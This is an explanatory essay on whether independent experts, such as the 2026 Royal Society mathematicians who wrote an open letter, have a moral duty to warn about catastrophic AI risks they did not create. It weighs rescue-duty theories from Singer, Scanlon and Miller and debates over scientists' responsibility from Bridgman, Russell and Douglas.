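# Do independent experts have a duty to warn about AI risks they did not create?

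## Which experts are independent, and what counts as a warning

Some people who understand the dangers of advanced AI had no part in building it, including university scientists, staff of government bodies that test AI systems, members of official panels and researchers who work on their own. Philosophers have long argued over what we owe strangers whose danger we did not cause, and a separate literature covers what scientists owe the public because of what they know. Both bear on whether these experts must speak up when they see a catastrophic AI risk, meaning a chance that AI causes death or damage on the scale of a whole society or more.

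On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of science. All 42 were fellows or foreign members of the Society. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and then states that none of the signatories has "any significant involvement with AI companies". They wanted the Society to declare the pace of development an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). A Ukrainian summary of that article, *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* by Коваленко (2026), adds that they asked the Society to use its standing to carry this judgement to the government and the press. They did not propose a plan for regulating AI or a moratorium.

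The signatories argued from their own subject. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* recounts that AI systems had been solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics since about the middle of May, and that on 8 September one of OpenAI's systems was claimed to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026) quotes a passage of the letter saying that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly "the level of a strong student" to settling several open research questions. In Коваленко's account, the signatories argued that if ability grows this fast in mathematics, one should expect fast growth in cyberattack, in the control of autonomous weapons, in the design of biological and chemical agents and in targeted disinformation. They concluded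 that nobody should dismiss the warnings of AI executives as exaggeration, and that a society that waits until the danger is plain to everyone will have waited too long.

The step from mathematics to weapons is the weakest in the argument. A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system quick and reliable feedback, while feedback from a laboratory experiment on a pathogen is slower and less reliable. Mathematicians may also not be experts on that step, though few people could better judge the speed of progress in their own field.

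In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the mathematician Ben Green (2026) explained why the declaration of interests mattered. He wrote that people who hear about existential risk from AI tend to ask whether the AI companies are just hyping their products, and that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. The post appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians and a corresponding fellow of the Society. Tao added a note at the top saying that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked in various collaborations with the AI industry.

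After Green invited other mathematicians to sign a second version, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), Times Higher Education counted almost 200 signatories within a day. By mid-November, Luckhurst put the later endorsements at 500.

The Society's response is less clear. On 29 October it held a meeting called "Mathematics in the age of AI" at its London headquarters, with about 300 people in the room and at least 700 online. Green, who had announced the letter, convened the meeting with Jon Keating, a colleague at Oxford. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes it as a response to recent events in mathematics but doesn't link it to the letter. The Society published a summary note on 16 November. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on Richard DeMillo's blog Number 10, reproduces the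 note's introduction in full. The introduction says the meeting covered discovery, the checking of proofs, human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture and the prospects of young researchers. It mentions no emergency, and no danger to anyone outside mathematics. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind, which seems an understatement, since they had asked the Society to alert the government and the meeting produced a note about how mathematicians will work.

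Eight days before the letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote in a thread that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Coxon was warning of a danger that his own work had helped create, and he drew on what colleagues told him in private. The mathematicians, by contrast, had built none of these systems and argued from what AI had done in their field.

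### Who is independent

An independent expert is someone who can judge an AI danger but neither builds the systems that pose it nor works for a firm that does. A creator is a person or firm whose work causes the danger. The distinction matters because the creator's duty to warn is easy to explain. Someone who digs a hole in the pavement has to fence it off, or at least tell people about it. It is harder to say whether a passer-by who merely notices the hole has a duty to warn others. The independent expert is in the passer-by's position, but is better able than most to recognise the danger.

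"Able to judge" deliberately includes people who have not yet reached a judgement, because whether to look into the risks is partly a choice. In September, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a private body that another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, was setting up. Gowers disclaims any expertise on extinction risk, and he writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that until then part of him had resisted thinking about it for fear of the responsibilities he might discover. He asks whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He had once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for much the same reason,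 having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. If only people who had already formed a view could have a duty to warn, anyone could escape that duty by refusing to look into the risks.

Independent experts work under very different arrangements, four of which matter here. Academics are paid by a university, often in a secure post, and may publish more or less what they like, but they usually cannot see systems that a company has not released. The Royal Society mathematicians are in this group, as is Gowers, who has an advisory role in addition to his academic career.

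Employees of a safety institute are in nearly the reverse position. A safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their dangers. (Tsimerman's institute, despite its name, is not one in this sense, because no government runs it.) Its staff may learn of a danger months before the public does. But they are public servants who report to superiors and have signed confidentiality agreements, so they have much more to consider than a professor does before alerting the newspapers.

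An outside evaluator is an organisation, such as the American nonprofit METR, that tests a developer's AI system under an agreement with that developer. Its staff see things that academics do not, but on terms the developer helped write, and a developer that dislikes the results can share less next time. A researcher with no institution is free of these constraints and lives on savings, small grants or an unrelated job. No employer can forbid them to speak, but none will defend them either, and officials have little reason to read their letters. Experts with better access to evidence of danger have generally given up more of their freedom to describe it.

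None of these positions guarantees independence, which comes in degrees. The mathematicians' letter set the limit at "significant" involvement, which can be read in many ways. One professor spent a week consulting for an AI company five years ago. Another pays two doctoral students out of a company grant. A third gets early access to new models and wants to keep it. None of them builds AI systems or works for a firm that does, so all three are independent experts under the definition. But each has something to lose by annoying a company, and the third has more to lose than the first.

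People want experts to be independent for two reasons. The first concerns causation, because an expert who did not contribute to a danger cannot owe a warning for having caused it, and any duty to warn must have another basis. The second concerns trust, because listeners want to know whether the speaker has a motive to exaggerate or downplay the danger. An expert can be independent in one sense but not the other. Tao's mathematical collaboration with a company may do very little to make AI dangerous, in which case he has about the same duty to warn as any other bystander, but he was still the wrong person to sign a letter whose authority rested on its signatories having no such ties. Former employees can be in the opposite position. After resigning, Coxon no longer worked for an AI firm and had no salary to protect, but three years of his research had already gone into the effort he was condemning,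 so he is still one of the risk's creators. Alex Turner, who according to Zeteo left Google DeepMind in June and backed Coxon's warning in September, is harder to classify because his job there was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Whether he helped create the risk depends on how far safety research inside a company contributes to the danger, which is disputed.

Under the causal test, a theorem that engineers took up decades later is not work that "brings the danger about" in any useful sense. Luckhurst points out that mathematics laid the groundwork for AI, and the signatories are mathematicians. But a test broad enough to count them as creators for that reason would count almost everyone, including every scientist.

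Freedom from company ties answers the charge of corporate hype, but experts can be biased in other ways. Mathematicians have their own interest in the pace of AI, because it may take away the work they love. Green opened the October meeting by saying that "much of what we value is under threat". Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that, in the same month as the letter, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a separate declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. A suspicious reader could see the letter to Nurse as another attempt to defend the profession. That suspicion does not discredit the letter, because its evidence about mathematics is public and others can check it.

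### What counts as a warning

To warn is to tell people who could act on a danger that it exists, how likely it seems and what the evidence is. The mathematicians' letter does most of this. Nurse cannot regulate AI, but he can reach people who can, and the letter names dangers and gives grounds for fearing them. It says less about how likely they are. Коваленко reports that the letter gives a considerable probability that AI will soon surpass human mathematicians, but this is not the probability of a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote a short post in reply to Coxon, which Zeteo reprints. He states the danger (AI could kill all humans), a likelihood (above 10% within the next decade) and a ground for it (Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than people do what people intend). His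 post is a more complete warning than the letter, although a creator wrote it.

Saying "how likely it seems" does not have to mean giving a percentage, which may be too much to ask of people who are honestly unsure. But an official who must choose between dangers can do little with concern alone, however extreme. Gowers, for example, stops short of a warning. He writes in a post that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, and that he only hopes to nudge a few readers towards taking the problem seriously. He is inviting people to look at the evidence, which may be the most that someone in his position can honestly do.

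Publishing a result is one of several activities that are easy to confuse with warning. A paper may show that a model can help an amateur make a poison, and so contain every fact a warning would need. But the author hasn't warned anyone if the paper's only readers are forty specialists who are left to draw the conclusion themselves. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result was not a warning, though the mathematicians took it as evidence for one.

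Warning differs from advising on request because the expert raises the subject. When a scientist answers a minister's question about AI and bioweapons, the minister has defined the task. The duty to warn matters most when nobody has asked, or when the minister has asked about the wrong danger and the scientist has to decide whether to say so.

Campaigning for a policy goes further than warning, and an expert could have a duty to warn the public without having a duty to campaign. In November 2025 fellows of the same academy wrote to the prime minister about the outcome of a review of the school curriculum. The Royal Society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2025) cites the alarming fact that almost half of working-age adults in the UK have numeracy no better than that expected of a child leaving primary school, and uses it to support a demand for "bold reform". Making such a demand requires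 a view about what would work, what it would cost and which priorities matter most, and knowing a danger well gives an expert no special authority on those points. The letter on AI is mostly a warning. Declaring an emergency is an action, but the signatories mainly asked the Society to pass the message on.

Whistleblowing usually means that a present or former member of an organisation reveals wrongdoing there to someone who can do something about it. Coxon's thread comes close, since he accused two former employers of acting irresponsibly. An academic who has never worked for an AI company cannot blow the whistle on it, but can warn without accusing it of anything, because a danger can be serious even when everyone has followed the rules. Staff at a safety institute might warn the public about what a model can do, or blow the whistle on a superior who suppressed that finding.

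### A duty that can be outweighed

Almost nobody thinks an expert must warn no matter what, so the question is whether experts have a pro tanto duty to warn, which is a duty that has real weight but that other considerations can outweigh. The idea goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote of "prima facie duties" in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you come across an accident where you could help. You should stop and help, but your promise was still a reason to keep going, and you now owe your friend an explanation. Many later philosophers prefer "pro tanto" ("to that extent") because "prima facie" suggests a duty that may turn out on inspection never to have existed.

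Suppose an evaluator has promised a developer confidentiality and then finds something frightening in its model. If there is a pro tanto duty to warn, it conflicts with the promise, and which one prevails depends on how bad the danger is and what else the evaluator can do about it. Even if the promise prevails, the duty still requires something of the evaluator, such as pressing the developer to act or asking to be released from the agreement. If warning were merely admirable, like giving a kidney to a stranger, the evaluator could stay silent and owe nobody a reason. Whether the duty exists therefore matters, even though it does not settle what any particular person must do.

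A duty to warn could be a bystander duty, which is a duty to prevent harm one did not cause simply because one can help, or a role duty, which comes with a job, an office, a profession or a contract. No employer had told the 42 mathematicians to write to Nurse. If they were obliged to, it was because they were in a position to help, because science carries obligations of its own, or perhaps because the public had paid for much of their training and research. Staff of a safety institute may have a duty to warn because of their job, but the same job may bar them from warning publicly.

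A separate question is how much the duty requires. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Taken at face value, this reasoning would justify nearly any sacrifice on nearly any evidence. One therefore needs to know how probable a danger must be before an expert should raise it, how to treat warnings that turn out to be false alarms, and how much damage to a career or reputation excuses silence. It is also unclear whether a mathematician who shares these fears still has to do anything once 42 fellows have written and another 500 mathematicians have added their names.

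## The duty to warn as a duty of rescue

If the 42 fellows had a duty to write to Nurse, the simplest explanation is the one that applies to a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond: they could help, and helping was cheap. For an expert who knows of a danger without having caused it, the argument runs as follows:

1. A grave harm threatens some people.
2. The expert has good reason to believe that it does.
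3. The people at risk, or those in charge of protecting them, do not know of the danger or do not believe in it.
4. A warning would lower the chance of the harm.
5. Warning would cost the expert little compared with the harm.
6. So the expert ought to warn.

The first five lines describe a situation but don't settle what anyone should do about it. Settling that requires a moral principle, and the philosophers Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon offer two well-known candidates.

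### How much a rescuer must give up

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. His principle has two versions. The strong version requires us to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". The qualified version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even that version requires us to save a drowning child, because muddying our clothes has no moral significance. Singer thought the strong version was correct and offered the qualified one because hardly anyone could deny it. Under the strong version, donors should keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieves.

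Neither version depends on who caused the danger, so both apply to independent experts as they stand. But Singer's example did not require an expert. He wrote that the facts of the famine were "beyond dispute" and that governments could not claim ignorance. The refugees needed money, whereas an AI expert contributes knowledge, on a subject where people dispute the facts. The premises about good reason and other people's ignorance therefore need a defence that Singer did not have to give.

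Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a rule about helping, we compare the objections of the person who would die without help and the person who would have to provide it. This leads to his Rescue Principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, which requires us to save people from a terrible fate if we can do so by making a "slight or even moderate sacrifice".

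Another of Scanlon's principles comes even closer to a duty to warn. He thinks that if you have information that would save someone years of effort on their life's project, it would be wrong to withhold it out of mere indifference, even though the person is in no desperate need. Liao, reviewing *What We Owe to Each Other* (2002), objects that by the same reasoning a very rich man would have to buy a yacht for a stranger who dreams of sailing round the world. That seems a fair objection to Scanlon's example, but it does little to weaken a duty to warn of death. Liao accepts that we may have to help people get what any good life requires, which surely includes staying alive. The rich man would also have to give up the money for the yacht, whereas someone who shares information still has it.

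Singer and Scanlon agree about rescues that require little sacrifice, but disagree as the sacrifice grows. If an expert's warning would very probably save several lives, Singer's strong principle requires it whether the expert must give up an afternoon, a few months for unpaid and unpleasant work, or a whole career. Even a career is not comparable in importance to several lives. Scanlon's principle requires the warning if it takes an afternoon, and probably if it takes a few months, but not if the expert must give up a career. Singer's qualified principle may require less than Scanlon's, because a few lost months are arguably a significant sacrifice, and any significant sacrifice excuses the expert.

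Davis (2023) describes the demanding and the moderate view as the two standard answers to what we owe distant strangers. Scanlon's contractualism does not clearly support the moderate one. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford used it to derive a "Stringent Principle", which can require great sacrifices, such as giving up most of your income and a lot of your spare time. She reasons that if even this is much less bad than the death it prevents, it is hard to see how the helper could reasonably object. Thomas Nagel thinks the helper could, and imagines telling the starving that he may refuse to "abandon most of the substance of my life to save yours". Wenar (2003), in *What we owe to distant others*, quotes that passage and concludes that contractualism tells us to weigh the victim's loss against the helper's sacrifice but provides "no guidance whatsoever" on how to do so. Barry (2012) argues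 against the demanding view in *How Much for the Child?*, saying that ordinarily you must make only a moderate sacrifice, even for a child dying in front of you.

Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, point out that psychiatrists must warn people threatened by a dangerous patient, although an American doctor who breaks confidentiality may face civil or criminal liability. They take this as evidence that a duty of rescue can require more than a small sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about bystanders, since psychiatrists chose a profession that comes with such duties.

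The two principles also differ on whether small risks to many people can be added together. Suppose a warning would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million. Across eight billion people, that prevents 8,000 deaths on average, and for Singer almost any personal sacrifice is small beside 8,000 deaths. Scanlon's original theory does not allow this addition, because only the objections of single individuals count against a principle. Each person can object only that the expert's silence left them with an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying, and few of us would ask a stranger to give up a career to spare us that. We could instead consider the objection of someone who actually dies in the catastrophe, which would be enormous. But if we measure objections by each person's risk beforehand, Scanlon's principle requires experts to warn only when doing so takes little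 sacrifice, unless the warning is likely to reduce the risk substantially.

### A leaking dam

A geologist on a walking holiday sees water seeping from the foot of an old earth dam. Seepage can be harmless, but this water is brown, so it is probably carrying soil from inside the dam, and the flow is getting stronger. She thinks the dam could burst within hours. Three hundred people live in the village downstream. The caretaker's hut is empty and nobody else is around. She has a phone, and calling the police, explaining what she has seen and waiting to show them the place would take up her afternoon.

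All five premises hold, and I doubt that many readers would let her walk on.

She did not build the dam, no one pays her to inspect it, and the villagers are strangers to her. They may even be foreigners, but according to David Miller's *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, we owe rescue to a stranger abroad as much as to one at home.

Her training matters because it lets her recognize the danger. An accountant on the same path would notice only a wet bank and would do nothing wrong by walking on. The same moral rule applies to both, but the geologist has good reason to believe that people are about to die. She has to reach someone who can act and make herself understood, but she does not have to mend the dam or lead the evacuation.

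Miller's own theory makes the case a little harder. He regards rescue as a strict duty of justice, owed to the victim by right, and he traces that right to a direct encounter between two people. When you are close to someone in danger, they usually depend on you alone, you meet face to face, and they are within the space around you for which you are responsible. The villagers are miles away and indoors, so only their dependence on the geologist remains. Miller allows exceptions, such as a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. The geologist looks like another. If so, someone can owe a warning to people she will never meet, provided they depend on her.

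### From the dam to AI

Suppose the water is only slightly cloudy, and the geologist puts the chance of a burst at one in ten. This weakens the premises that a grave harm threatens and that she has good reason to believe it. She can still report the one-in-ten chance and let the police decide how to respond. This leaves open how small the chance must be before she may keep quiet.

Uncertainty about AI is harder to handle than uncertainty about a dam. Engineers have records of dams that leaked or burst, but nobody has a record of societies that built machines more capable than themselves. Two AI experts are also more likely to disagree than two geologists inspecting the same dam. That disagreement is a reason for an expert to state the evidence carefully and mention that other competent people read it differently, but the evidence can still help the people who have to decide.

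A warning can also do harm. People get hurt in evacuations, and a minister who hears how powerful AI may become might decide to build it faster. In *Islands in a Sea of Obligation*, Schmidtz lists uncertainty about whether intervening does more harm than good as one obstacle to a general duty of rescue. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* similarly argues that the costs of helping include "recipient-relative costs" as well as costs to the helper. This is a serious objection to careless warnings because it casts doubt on the premise that speaking would reduce the danger. An expert can often meet it by choosing a different listener or leaving out details that an attacker could use.

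Now suppose the village is empty in winter and the dam will probably hold until summer, when campers arrive. The geologist cannot say who will be in danger. All five premises still hold, so the case challenges the principle behind them. On Miller's account, there has been no encounter, and no particular person yet depends on her. He defends this restriction partly by arguing that a duty to everyone we could help would take over our lives, whereas we rarely come across someone drowning.

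Rulli and Millum reply that it is very hard to say what makes a victim "identifiable" in a way that matters morally. We must save a drowning child even if we don't know the child's name, yet most people regard giving to malnourished children in Calcutta as charity, even for visitors who see them up close. Rulli and Millum argue that an identifiable victim is one whose need catches our attention. Their example is Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after Oregon's Medicaid programme refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. His case was all over television, and the outrage owed more to publicity than to whose need was greatest. *Living High and Letting Die* (Unger, 1996) gives much the same explanation for why we react differently to nearby and distant need.

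Miller's worry about unlimited demands also has less force against a duty to warn than against a duty to give. A donor can always send money to help another child, but most experts can say something useful about only a few dangers. It would also be odd if the geologist had to warn the villagers but could ignore future campers, who would be killed too, because they had not yet booked.

The next change gives the people who must act on the warning a reason to ignore it. In the original case, the police would evacuate the village as a matter of course. Suppose instead that the owner earns money by keeping the reservoir full, and the mayor, who faces an election, does not want a panic. The premise that a warning would lower the chance of harm is now much weaker. Most warnings about AI have the same problem. To act on them, a company would have to delay a product or a government would have to pass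 a law, and either might fear that a rival would carry on regardless.

The premise requires only a lower chance of harm, however, and a warning that takes little effort may be worth giving even when it will probably fail. Officials who ignore it are to blame for their neglect, but that does not show that the expert should have said nothing. The likelihood of failure does change how much work the duty involves. In an article on rescue in The Philosophers' Magazine, the rescuer pulls a child from the pond and realises that it will die within hours if left on the bank, because it also needs food and medical care. Sending a letter that nobody reads is like leaving the child on the bank. If the aim is to make people safer, the expert may have to find out who can act, follow up, and explain the evidence again in terms a minister can use. Wenar complains that moral theorists rely on simple assumptions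 about how the rich can help the poor, when nobody can know what to do without studying which kinds of aid work. In much the same way, experts need to study which kinds of warning work.

Finally, suppose that five other geologists have already called about the dam this year. The officials know of the danger, so the premise that they are ignorant is partly false, but they may still not believe the warnings, perhaps because the dam is still standing. The philosopher Per Bauhn's *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* distinguishes help that would be sufficient to prevent a harm from help that is also necessary. A sixth call that repeats the others may be neither. It is worth more if the geologist has measured something new, or if the officials distrust the earlier callers for a reason that does not apply to her. Green claimed this second advantage for the mathematicians.

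Each change on its own leaves the geologist with a reason to call, but their effects multiply. If the chance of a burst is one in ten, and the chance that anyone acts on her call is one in twenty, the call has one chance in 200 of saving the village. It would still save one and a half lives on average and take her only an afternoon. If the call would cost her a year's salary, Singer would still want her to make it, while a follower of Scanlon could reasonably hesitate. Warnings about AI combine all four changes, so the rescue argument is much more secure when warning requires little sacrifice.

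### Experts and creators

People who create AI risks have reasons to warn about them that independent experts lack. They impose the risks on others, usually without asking. They gain salary, shares or reputation from doing so, so it seems fair that they bear the burden of making the risks known. They also hold evidence that almost nobody else can see, such as tests of unreleased models, although safety institutes and outside evaluators see some of it. The other reasons to warn apply to independent experts too: they know of a grave danger, others do not know of it or believe in it, and speaking might help.

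A case of Scanlon's shows what imposing a risk adds to the duty to warn. A city has to dig up hazardous waste near people's homes. Digging will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone who comes close, but leaving the waste would be worse. The officials may go ahead if they warn people to stay indoors. In a later version of the case, they know the warnings will attract some curious people to the site, so more people will be injured than if they removed the waste in secret. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, contractualists still think the officials must warn, because people have reason to want control over the risks they run and to object when officials hide information from them.

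The officials may dig only if they warn the city's residents. By the same reasoning, a developer who secretly exposes the public to a serious danger wrongs them even if no harm results. An independent expert doesn't expose anyone to the danger, so staying silent cannot wrong people in that way. The public has the same interest in the information whoever supplies it, but can do less with it than the city's residents, who can shut their windows. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone can do little except pressure politicians and companies.

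Creators may also owe more than a warning. The engineer of a failing dam has to help drain it, and an AI researcher who believes the work is reckless may have to stop doing it. Coxon both resigned and spoke out. An independent expert has no such work to stop, so a good warning may be all that the rescue argument requires of them.

To test whether the independent expert's duty to warn is weaker than that of someone who helped create the risk, one has to keep everything else the same. Suppose the geologist is at the dam with an engineer who years ago approved the cheap soil that is now washing out of it. Both understand what they see, either could save the village with one call, and the call would require the same sacrifice from each. If the caller would lose an afternoon, both must call, and the engineer's extra reason makes little practical difference. If the caller would lose a year's salary,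 many people would say that the engineer must still call but would be less sure about the geologist.

That difference may mean that the outsider's duty is weaker than the engineer's, so that she does nothing wrong if she keeps quiet to avoid that sacrifice. Or her duty may be as strong as his, so that she does wrong but we blame her less. The usual excuses for an outsider are that she doubted her own judgement or assumed that the people in charge already knew, and these are good excuses for many academics who have kept quiet about AI. But neither excuse applies in this case, where both people know exactly the same things, and the engineer still seems bound to sacrifice more. That suggests that the outsider's duty is weaker, at least when the sacrifice is large. Singer's strong principle implies that it is not weaker, since it compares only what each would lose with what each could prevent,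 and anyone who accepts it has to explain away the feeling that the engineer owes more.

Many philosophers would explain the difference by saying it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that views which judge acts only by their results can require you to kill one innocent person to save two, and to give up your own life for two others. Most people reject both demands, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm helps explain why. If a company releases a dangerous system and people die, the company has done harm, while a professor who said nothing has allowed it. But the distinction cannot show that saying nothing is permissible, because someone who walks past the drowning child also only allows a death, and that is still wrong. The distinction can also be hard to apply. One researcher among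 thousands may contribute very little to a dangerous model, and a professor who has publicly called AI safe does more than allow harm if she changes her mind and doesn't correct what she said.

### A strict duty or one with latitude

Violetta Igneski's *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue, which requires a particular act, from an imperfect duty to help the needy, which requires you to make helping them one of your aims and act on it but lets you choose how. Igneski does not claim that either duty is stronger. The geologist's duty is of the perfect kind, since she cannot fulfil it by calling next month or by donating to flood relief instead.

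The difference matters most to experts who have other useful work to do. Miller imagines a man on his way to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall without him. He passes a drowning child, and Miller thinks he must stop, even though more people will die if he misses the plane. If the duty to warn about AI were strict in this sense, a researcher could not delay a warning to finish work on AI safety, however valuable that work was. If the duty allowed latitude, she could delay, as long as the work served the same aim.

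Some duties to warn about AI do seem strict. Suppose an academic discovers that a public model gives working instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that the developer has not noticed. There is an obvious person to tell, every day of delay matters, and no other good deed would be a substitute. By contrast, a mathematician who thinks that AI is advancing too fast might sign a letter, brief an MP or, like Gowers, advise an institute, and it would be strange to insist on any one of these.

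Miller's test of a strict duty supports the same conclusion. He thinks a bystander who cannot swim may use reasonable force to make a strong swimmer attempt a rescue, for example by threatening to throw an expensive camera into the sea. But hardly anyone would let Green threaten to destroy a colleague's laptop to get a signature. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, argue that a positive duty to blow the whistle may be morally defensible, but that legislating it is not feasible.

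Latitude about when to help can easily become an excuse for never helping, but the time available limits how long someone can wait. A person who came to believe in Gowers's hypothetical 30% chance of extinction within five years could not reasonably wait four years before speaking. As the danger gets closer and fewer useful options remain, a duty with latitude comes closer to requiring what a strict one would.

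Another way to escape the duty to warn is to refuse to look into the danger. Miller thinks that we have no duty to go where we are likely to have to rescue someone, and that a person who deliberately avoids such places is "something of a moral louse" but wrongs nobody. On this view, an expert who chooses not to think about the dangers of AI wrongs nobody either. Her excuse is weaker if she has a duty to make other people's safety one of her aims, since it is hard to have that aim while taking care not to find out who is in danger.

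It is also odd to rely on passers-by at all. *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics* criticises philosophers for treating rescues as "random, unanticipated, unavoidable" events in which context does not matter. AI risks are neither random nor unanticipated, and many are avoidable. Miller himself says that where people are likely to need rescuing, the job should go to paid professionals such as lifeguards. Similarly, a village below an old dam is badly governed if its safety depends on passing tourists rather than an inspector. If governments had enough capable AI inspectors, and listened to them, mathematicians would have much less reason to write letters.

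## Whether scientific expertise and professional codes add to the duty

In the rescue argument, the geologist's training lets her see that brown water means a failing dam. She is then bound by the same rule as anyone else who understood the danger. Many scientists have thought they owe the public more than this, and some less. They argued about it most fiercely after Hiroshima, when physicists had to decide what duties came with knowing more about the bomb than anyone else.

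### Bridgman against Russell

In October 1945 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman told an audience that responsibility for the atomic bomb "falls upon the shoulders" of the government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). A year later, in *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1946, published 1947), he made a general case against putting a special moral burden on scientists. He argued that understanding nature takes everything we have, so anyone who attempts it "can dare to accept no handicaps". The philosopher Heather Douglas, who quotes this passage in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), takes him to mean that knowledge is so valuable to society that society must give up its other moral claims on the people who produce it.

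The handicaps Bridgman had in mind were limits on a scientist's tools and subject matter. A duty to warn about systems that somebody else built limits neither. A mathematician who signs a letter to the Royal Society can still work on any theorem she likes. Warning does take time, and a scientist who spent every spare hour on it would be handicapped, but that objection applies only to a very demanding duty.

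Bridgman himself later came close to accepting something similar. In a 1950 passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that scientists appreciate certain aspects of the relation between science and society better than anyone else, and that if they do not insist on them "no one else will". He was writing about the place of science in society, and probably not about dangers to the public, but people who believe in a duty to warn reason the same way.

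Bertrand Russell took the other side in a 1960 essay on the social responsibilities of scientists, reprinted in *Fact and Fiction* (Russell, 1961). He wrote that a scientist is also a citizen, and that anyone with a special skill owes it to the public to try to get that skill used for the common good. He argued that scientists' skill was needed because facts about how deadly nuclear fallout is have no influence while they "remain buried in scientific journals". Ministers are too busy to look for them and hear only what their subordinates think good for them. Arms manufacturers have money at stake, patriots like secrecy, and the public would rather read about divorces and murders. Russell thought that only scientists had the authority to contradict colleagues who had become "merchants of death".

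At one point Russell argues that since scientists can do a certain kind of public work better than others, "it is part of their duty to do it". But being better at something isn't enough to create a duty to do it. The best pianist in town, for example, has no duty to play at every wedding. Russell's inference also requires that the stakes be high and that few others can do the work, as was the case with nuclear war. With those conditions added, his argument looks much like the rescue argument.

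Russell also did not think one should censure scientists for keeping quiet. An astronomer had told him that his telescope existed only because very rich men had paid for it, and other scientists depended on governments in the same way. Russell called this a tragic dilemma. It is odd to believe in a duty and never blame anyone for breaking it, but he may have thought that what a scientist stood to lose could outweigh the duty or excuse breaking it.

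Russell wanted scientists to contradict experts who were telling the public not to worry. In AI, some of the people who build the systems are warning the public, and much of the public suspects that these warnings are advertising. An independent expert may therefore do as much good by confirming a warning or correcting its errors as by issuing a new one.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped lead the project that built the bomb, stood somewhere between the two. In his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) held that a scientist's true responsibility is to "the integrity and vigor of his science". But he added that most scientists are also teachers of a sort, so they have a responsibility to communicate the truths they have found, which he called "at least a collective if not an individual responsibility". On this view, physicists as a body had to tell the public what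 they knew, though a particular physicist might leave it to others. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, also considers what scientists owe as a group. Individual scientists often have no guidance on how to rank producing knowledge against serving society, and he argues that a group can do both if its members have different responsibilities.

### What Douglas asks of scientists

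Douglas rejects Bridgman's exemption by distinguishing the general moral responsibilities we have simply as people from the role responsibilities that come with positions we take up. A role usually adds to our duties. Parents, for example, take on duties to their children and keep all their duties to everybody else. In rare cases a role removes a duty. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, although the rest of us might have to, but this works only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime.

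Science has no such arrangement. To relieve scientists of their general responsibilities, outsiders would have to follow every research project from start to finish, with the power to overrule the scientists at each decision. That would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. So scientists must think about consequences themselves, for the same reason that drivers must. Douglas says explicitly that the power of science makes this responsibility more urgent but is not its source.

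The general responsibility is to avoid recklessness and negligence. Douglas takes her definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but through some fault. You are negligent if you burn the brush off a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire, and reckless if you light it knowing that it may spread.

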